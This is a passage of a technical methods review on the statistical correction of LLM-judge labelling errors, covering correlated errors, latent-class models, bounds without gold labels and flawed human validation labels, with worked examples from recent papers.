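In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check was supposed to stop bad conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while human reviewers found 23 defects, such as wrong items in the cart and orders that customers could not confirm.

Rogan–Gladen can't recover defects that the judge never flags. When the observed rate is zero and J is positive, the corrected rate is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise. If specificity is perfect and the measured sensitivity is zero, J is zero and the formula is undefined. PPI avoids a wrong answer only because it relies on the human labels. Likewise, if a judge flags nothing for either of two models, the comparison shows a tie however different the models are.

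The cause was partly in the software. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the underlying LLM judge had written notes about possible bugs in 125. Of these, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, but the judge had no category for such problems, and 113 of the notes ended up under "brand voice". The automatic check also did not use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. Adding the missing categories and connecting the scores to the check would help more here than any statistical correction.

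Even a judge that flags something may be of little help if nobody has measured its specificity. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.20 flags 10% of conversations. The corrected rate is 50% if specificity is perfect and 33% if it is 0.95.

### Choosing a method and reporting it

The choice depends mainly on which models the team has human labels for:

- With labels from every model, use tuned PPI separately for each. All the models should answer the same questions, and the analysis should keep each question's answers together, which usually makes the difference more precise.
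- If J is close to zero for one of the models, or the judge flags almost nothing, report the human labels alone and find out what is wrong with the judge.
- If a new model has no labels, collect some before comparing it with the others. If that is impossible, report the range of differences that plausible error rates allow.
- Reuse error rates only after measuring sensitivity and specificity on each of the models. The corrected difference should also be larger than the bias that the remaining uncertainty about those rates could cause.

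A reader can judge the result only if the report gives both raw and corrected scores, names the correction, and states how many labels came from each model and how the team chose them. It should list sensitivity, specificity and J for every model, with confidence intervals, and the difference in each between models. It should state which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers, since an interval calculated as if the judge's error rates were known exactly will be too narrow. If the team reused one model's error rates for another, it has to disclose this and give evidence that they apply. Fiedler adds that when these figures look bad, the team should weaken its claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

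## Working with unreliable human labels or none

The corrections described so far treat human labels as the truth. Some teams have no human labels, perhaps because few experts could provide them, and others have labels from coders who often disagreed. Statisticians have developed methods for both situations, each of which relies on an assumption about how annotators err in place of reliable labels. Most of these methods assume some form of independence that LLMs tend to violate.

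### Inferring accuracy from agreement

The classic method is the latent-class model, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It infers the true label, which nobody observes, from the labels of several imperfect annotators. Three annotators who give yes/no labels can produce eight patterns of labels for a text. Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain in their lecture *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* that the frequencies of these patterns provide seven equations for seven unknowns: the true share of positives, and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity.

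The equations have a single solution if every annotator does better than chance and their errors are conditionally independent, meaning independent among texts with the same true label. The true label is then the only reason annotators agree more often than chance, so higher agreement implies higher accuracy.

Suppose three judges grade answers of which half are harmful. Each is right about 80% of the harmful answers and 80% of the harmless ones, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.39. As in the earlier kappa example, any two of them agree on about 80.5% of answers. The latent-class model ignores the correlation, so it looks for the accuracy *a* at which two independent judges would agree that often:

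*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.805

*a* = (1 + √(2 × 0.805 − 1)) / 2 = 0.89

The researcher concludes that the judges are 89% accurate. No test of fit would reveal the mistake, because three independent judges with that accuracy would produce the same patterns, all agreeing on about 707 answers in 1,000 and splitting on the other 293. The model also implies that the majority vote is right 97% of the time. The true figure can't be above 90%, because any two judges are both wrong on 10.2% of answers.

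The same thing happens with real labels. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) uses 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had labelled as toxic or not. Expert labels put the toxic share at 65%. Of the toxic responses, 14.2% were missed by all three LLMs, whereas independent errors would have produced 4.5%. Solving the seven equations with the published frequencies gives a toxic share of about 51% and a sensitivity for GPT-4 of 0.97, when its actual sensitivity was 0.80. The calculation counts toxic responses that all three LLMs missed as harmless ones that all three labelled correctly. GPT-4's uncorrected labels give a toxic share of 56%, which is closer to the experts' 65%.

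Dell and Rambachan tested whether LLM labels for congressional bills and immigration speeches were conditionally independent. When the same model labelled the texts with two different prompts, the dependence between its errors was 3 to 6 times the threshold for rejecting independence on the bills, and 8 to 20 times on the speeches. Errors were also strongly correlated across models. The test treats the original human labels as correct, so when a human label is wrong, LLMs that give the right label are counted as making the same mistake. That probably explains some of the correlation, but models also share errors on benchmarks with answer keys.

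A fourth annotator adds six spare equations, which can expose some correlated errors but not a misunderstanding that every annotator shares. Suppose 20% of group B's posts are hostile, and another 12% are harmless but written in a blunt dialect. Each LLM marks as hostile 90% of both kinds and 5% of the remaining posts, and its errors are otherwise random. With any number of LLMs, the statistical model will estimate that 32% of posts are hostile and that each LLM has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It will fit perfectly, even though the 32% includes the harmless posts in the blunt dialect.

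### Independence among similar texts

Egami and Shin replace conditional independence with a weaker assumption in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (August 2026). Errors need to be independent only among texts with the same true label and observed features. These features can include length, language, the group being compared, and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style).

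For example, several LLMs might wrongly flag 30% of harmless posts in one dialect and 5% of other harmless posts. Their errors are correlated over all posts, because they all do worse on that dialect. Within each dialect the errors may still be independent, and then the method works:

1. From the patterns of agreement, estimate each LLM's sensitivity and false-alarm rate for texts with given features.
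2. Turn each label (1 or 0) into a score, (label − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate). With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a positive label becomes 1.12 and a negative one −0.06. These scores average 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones.
3. Combine the scores of three LLMs as *M*₁*M*₂ + *M*₁*M*₃ + *M*₂*M*₃ − 2*M*₁*M*₂*M*₃. This also averages 1 or 0, and it still does if the estimated error rates of one LLM are wrong.
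4. Use the combined score in place of the true label in the regression.

Because the method lets error rates vary by group, it can correct differential error. It can't correct a shared mistake whose cause is missing from the features, such as a kind of irony that the embeddings don't capture or a gap in the prompt that every LLM received. Knowing a post's dialect also doesn't help if the LLMs flag hostile and harmless posts in that dialect equally often, because their labels then contain no information about which posts are hostile.

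Egami and Shin offer ways to test the assumption that the LLMs' errors are independent without trusted labels, but these require at least four LLMs if the labels are yes/no. A researcher can check whether the statistical model fits the patterns in the LLMs' labels and whether different sets of three LLMs give similar results. LLMs that all confuse bluntness with hostility could still pass these checks, so passing does not prove independence. With a small sample of trusted labels, a researcher can test directly whether the errors are correlated, even with only three LLMs.

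Errors can also be correlated within groups of LLMs, as long as at least three groups are independent of one another. Egami and Shin suggest putting GPT models in one group, Claude models in another and an open model in a third. This may not help much, since *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that errors were almost as strongly correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Human coders who can't see the LLMs' labels may be a better third group, even if they are less accurate, because their mistakes are more likely to differ from the LLMs' mistakes.

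The method did fairly well in a test on real data. The test used 1,412 online complaints in China to estimate whether officials were less likely to report a complaint to their superiors if it accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. With expert labels for every complaint, the logistic regression coefficient was −1.04. With labels from one LLM at a time, it ranged from −1.87 to −0.39. The method combined three LLMs and gave −0.84 without any expert labels. Over repeated resampling, its 95% confidence intervals contained the expert result 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for the single LLMs and 98% for the DSL correction with 500 expert labels. The method's coverage fell short of 95%, as one would expect if the LLMs still shared some errors.

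A team with a small random sample of trusted labels can use the methods together, with the combined score as the prediction in DSL. The correction is then valid even if the LLMs' errors are correlated.

### Asking one LLM many times

Some researchers have one LLM label each text several times and treat the labels as if they came from separate annotators. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested this with seven open-weight models that judged ten times per item whether an answer matched a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

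The ordinary latent-class model then treats consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the language models' error rates in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and none of its 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate contained the true value.

Zhang and Martinez use a beta-binomial model, which gives each wrong answer its own probability of being accepted by the LLM, drawn from a beta distribution, instead of assuming the same probability for all of them. An extra parameter measures how much these probabilities vary and equals the correlation between two ratings of the same item. The model generally needs at least five ratings per item and an LLM with a Youden's J above zero.

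This can account for an LLM's tendency to repeat its own mistakes if the tendency isn't too strong. On the balanced set, about 90% of the 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate contained the true value, though the intervals averaged 53 points wide. If an LLM gives the same answer every time, ten ratings contain no more information than one, and the statistical model can't distinguish consistent mistakes from consistently correct answers. In simulations with ten ratings per item, the true error rates added up to 0.25. The statistical model underestimated this total by only 0.02 when the correlation was 0.50, but by 0.10 at 0.75 and 0.19 at 0.90. The real LLMs' correlations on the balanced set ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

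The estimated share of correct answers was off by about 3 points on average when J was above 0.8, and by 34 points when it was below 0.2. In seven cases J was zero or negative, and the model ranked right and wrong answers in reverse order. A researcher needs some reference labels to find out which of these situations applies.

Zhang and Martinez also extend the model to estimate treatment effects. That version rules out differential error by assuming that the LLM's error rates are the same in the treated and untreated groups.

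### Separating quality from shared tastes

Judges may also share a preference, such as one for long answers. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate such preferences from quality using the correlations among the scores of 11 to 20 judges. Their method attributes these correlations to a few hidden factors that influence many judges and to direct links between particular judges. It treats the strongest factor as quality and the other factors as bias, and gives more weight to judges whose scores follow the quality factor.

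On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE came closer to the human scores than simple averaging, majority voting and two other methods. On six datasets with yes/no labels or preferences, the version of CARE designed for such data was more accurate than all the older methods on five. On the sixth, a test of which of two answers is safer, CARE was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 73.5% for an older method. The Dawid–Skene model was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a simple majority vote.

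CARE can account for a bias that influences the judges' scores less than quality does and affects some judges more than others. If a shared bias toward length influences the scores more than quality does, the strongest factor is length, and CARE gives the most weight to the judges with the strongest bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the right factor when this is a risk. But if length and quality influence every judge's scores in the same proportions, no weighting of the judges can separate the two.

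Checks without reference labels can identify faulty judges. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues compared five LLM judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They found that some of the coach's answers had been cut off and that one judge reported hallucinations that the others did not. They use such checks only to narrow the list of judges before experts grade a sample, because judges that agree may share a bias.

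### Assuming only a minimum accuracy

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that if a researcher assumes nothing about how LLMs' errors are correlated and has no other information, the labels are compatible with any true share of toxic responses from 0% to 100%. This holds however many LLMs there are, because all their labels could be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that LLMs flag toxic responses at least as often as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

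They therefore start from a minimum accuracy that other data have established. If an LLM marks a share *w* of items as positive, its sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity is at least *b*, then

(*w* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ true share ≤ *w* / *a*

The upper limit applies if the LLM raises no false alarms and misses as many positives as *a* allows, and the lower limit applies if it misses none and raises as many false alarms as *b* allows. For GPT-4's toxicity labels, the range is 50% to 71%, or 47% to 74% after accounting for uncertainty in the measured accuracy. Both ranges contain the true value, 65%.

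Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 did not narrow the range. Storing how many LLMs marked each response, but not which ones, widened it to between 35% and 73%. A team that uses several LLMs should therefore keep each one's labels.

These limits hold however the LLMs correlate with each other, but they can fail if the minimum is wrong. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the sequence of actions it reads, so researchers can't in general apply error rates measured on one AI agent to another.

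Dell and Rambachan suggest reporting how far an LLM's performance would have to fall below its benchmark results to change the conclusion. In the hostility example, the LLM marks 22% of group A's posts and 30% of group B's as hostile. If its sensitivity in group A is at least 0.90, the true rate there is at most 24.4%. B is then certain to be more hostile only if specificity in B is at least 0.93. A reader who doubts that specificity is that high for B's dialect has good reason to doubt the finding, and in the example it is only 0.85.

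### When correction moves an estimate the wrong way

A correction that relies on human labels carries over any errors in them. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines this problem using 10,489 television advertisements and 14,164 human annotations of features such as whether an ad is "narrative". Two coders rarely agree fully on such features.

Suppose sales really rise by 10 units for each extra point on a scale of how narrative an ad is. The human scores have a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of their variance reflects real differences between ads and the rest is random error. A regression on these scores gives an effect of 10 × 0.6 = 6. Having humans score more ads narrows the confidence interval around 6, not 10. If an LLM's scores have a reliability of 0.8, a regression on them gives 8, and correcting that estimate with the human scores moves it to 6, further from the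 true effect of 10.

The paper found signs of this in the real ads. Uncorrected LLM estimates were sometimes closer than human-label estimates to a reliability-adjusted approximation of the true effect, particularly for the features on which people disagreed most. Standard validation measures do not easily identify these cases. A researcher can't simply trust the larger estimate, because an LLM's systematic errors can also inflate an effect.

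The proposed remedy is a second person who independently rates ads with known outcomes. The second rating serves as an instrumental variable, which in its simplest form gives

effect = covariance(outcome, second rating) / covariance(first rating, second rating)

If the raters' errors are purely random, they affect neither covariance. If the true scores have a variance of 1, the example gives 10 / 1 = 10.

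Correcting the estimate with a second rater works only if the second rater's errors are unrelated to both the first rater's errors and the outcome. If both raters tend to mistake celebrity ads for narrative ones, the covariance between their ratings might rise from 1 to 1.25, which would lower the estimate from 10 to 8. If celebrities also increase sales, the covariance between the second rater's ratings and sales is wrong too. Raters should therefore work separately and not know the outcomes. The correction also needs more data as reliability falls.

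Yes/no labels need a different calculation because their errors depend on the truth, since false positives occur only on negative items and false negatives only on positive ones. If two raters are each right 85% of the time on a balanced category, using one rater's labels shrinks a true effect of 10 to 7, and the simple formula above then estimates the true effect at about 14.

When the label is the outcome, human labellers whose error rates differ between groups can create a false gap that correction based on their labels won't remove. Suppose they catch every hostile post but wrongly mark 5% of the harmless posts in group A and 10% of those in group B. If the true rate of hostile posts is 20% in both groups, the corrected rates will approach 24% and 28%.

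### Mistakes that people and LLMs share

Human labels are least useful as a check when people make the same mistakes as the LLM. Annotators may react to the same features of a text, such as a party's name, or they may see the LLM's label and accept it.

In the original two-group example, the LLM's labels show hostility rates of 22% and 30% when both true rates are 20%. If the human labellers see the LLM's label for each post and accept half of its mistakes, their labels show rates of 21% and 25%, so correcting the LLM's estimates with them leaves half of the false gap. Measured against these labels, the LLM's accuracy in group B is 93%, while its true accuracy is 86%.

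A team can measure how much seeing the LLM's labels influences human annotators by hiding those labels for a random half of the validation sample. If annotators agree with the LLM more often when they can see its labels, the team should use only the labels that annotators gave without seeing the LLM's.

Asking more people or models to review a label may not reveal a mistake they share. In *JABER*, a paper on quality control, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) point out that repeated approval can mean either that the label is right or that a shared bias leads every reviewer to accept a wrong one. They prove that a system that treats each approval as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

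Suppose 70 of 100 labels are right, 20 contain ordinary mistakes, and 10 are wrong in a way that appeals to every reviewer, such as favoring the longer of two answers. Reviewers approve 90% of the right labels, 20% of the ordinary mistakes and 90% of the appealing ones. After five approvals, a calculation that treats the reviews as independent gives a 99% chance that the label is right. The real chance is 87.5%, because almost all the surviving labels are either right or appealing mistakes, in a ratio of 7 to 1. Further reviews can't raise it, because reviewers approve both kinds at the same rate.

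Yang and colleagues show that a fresh label can sometimes distinguish a correct label from one that reviewers accept because of a shared bias, even when more reviews can't. Someone who labels the text without seeing the first label might avoid its mistake, but will probably repeat it if the mistake comes from a preference for longer answers that everyone shares. Their method tracks correctness and bias together to decide whether to accept a label, review it, replace it or send it for a final decision. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the combined penalty for errors and extra work by about 5% on average, compared with tracking the two separately. Their proof that these decisions are optimal assumes that the effects of the biases on reviewers are already known, and a team would usually need trusted labels to learn them.

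### Is human judgment the truth?

Researchers disagree about what an LLM's label should match. Dell and Rambachan set out three positions:

- A careful human procedure defines the category. An LLM makes an error whenever it departs from what trained experts would say after applying a detailed codebook.
- The LLM's output defines the category, so there is no error to correct. But when researchers used several models and prompts to label congressional speeches, the estimated gap between the parties' tone on immigration changed in size and significance. On this view, each combination of model and prompt measures something different.
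- The category is latent, and people and LLMs are both imperfect instruments for measuring it.

The third position is attractive because human coders make mistakes, and an LLM may apply a long codebook more consistently than a tired person. But if no label is taken as the truth, researchers have to infer errors from how the instruments relate to each other, and the usual method assumes an independence between instruments that Dell and Rambachan's tests reject. They conclude that a validation sample is still the cleanest solution if it contains the best measurement the researcher can defend, with experts applying a documented codebook and settling their disagreements. Such labels are expensive, but a study needs them for only a small sample.

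The right standard also depends on the question. If a study measures how hostile ordinary readers find a post, the average reader's reaction is the correct answer by definition, and an LLM that disagrees with it is wrong. Individual reactions are still noisy, so the study needs several readers per post, drawn from the population it describes. If a safety test checks whether an answer would help someone make a poison, people's impressions are only evidence. A chemist might find that convincing instructions would not work, in which case the LLM judge and the human graders who marked the answer as harmful all made the same mistake.
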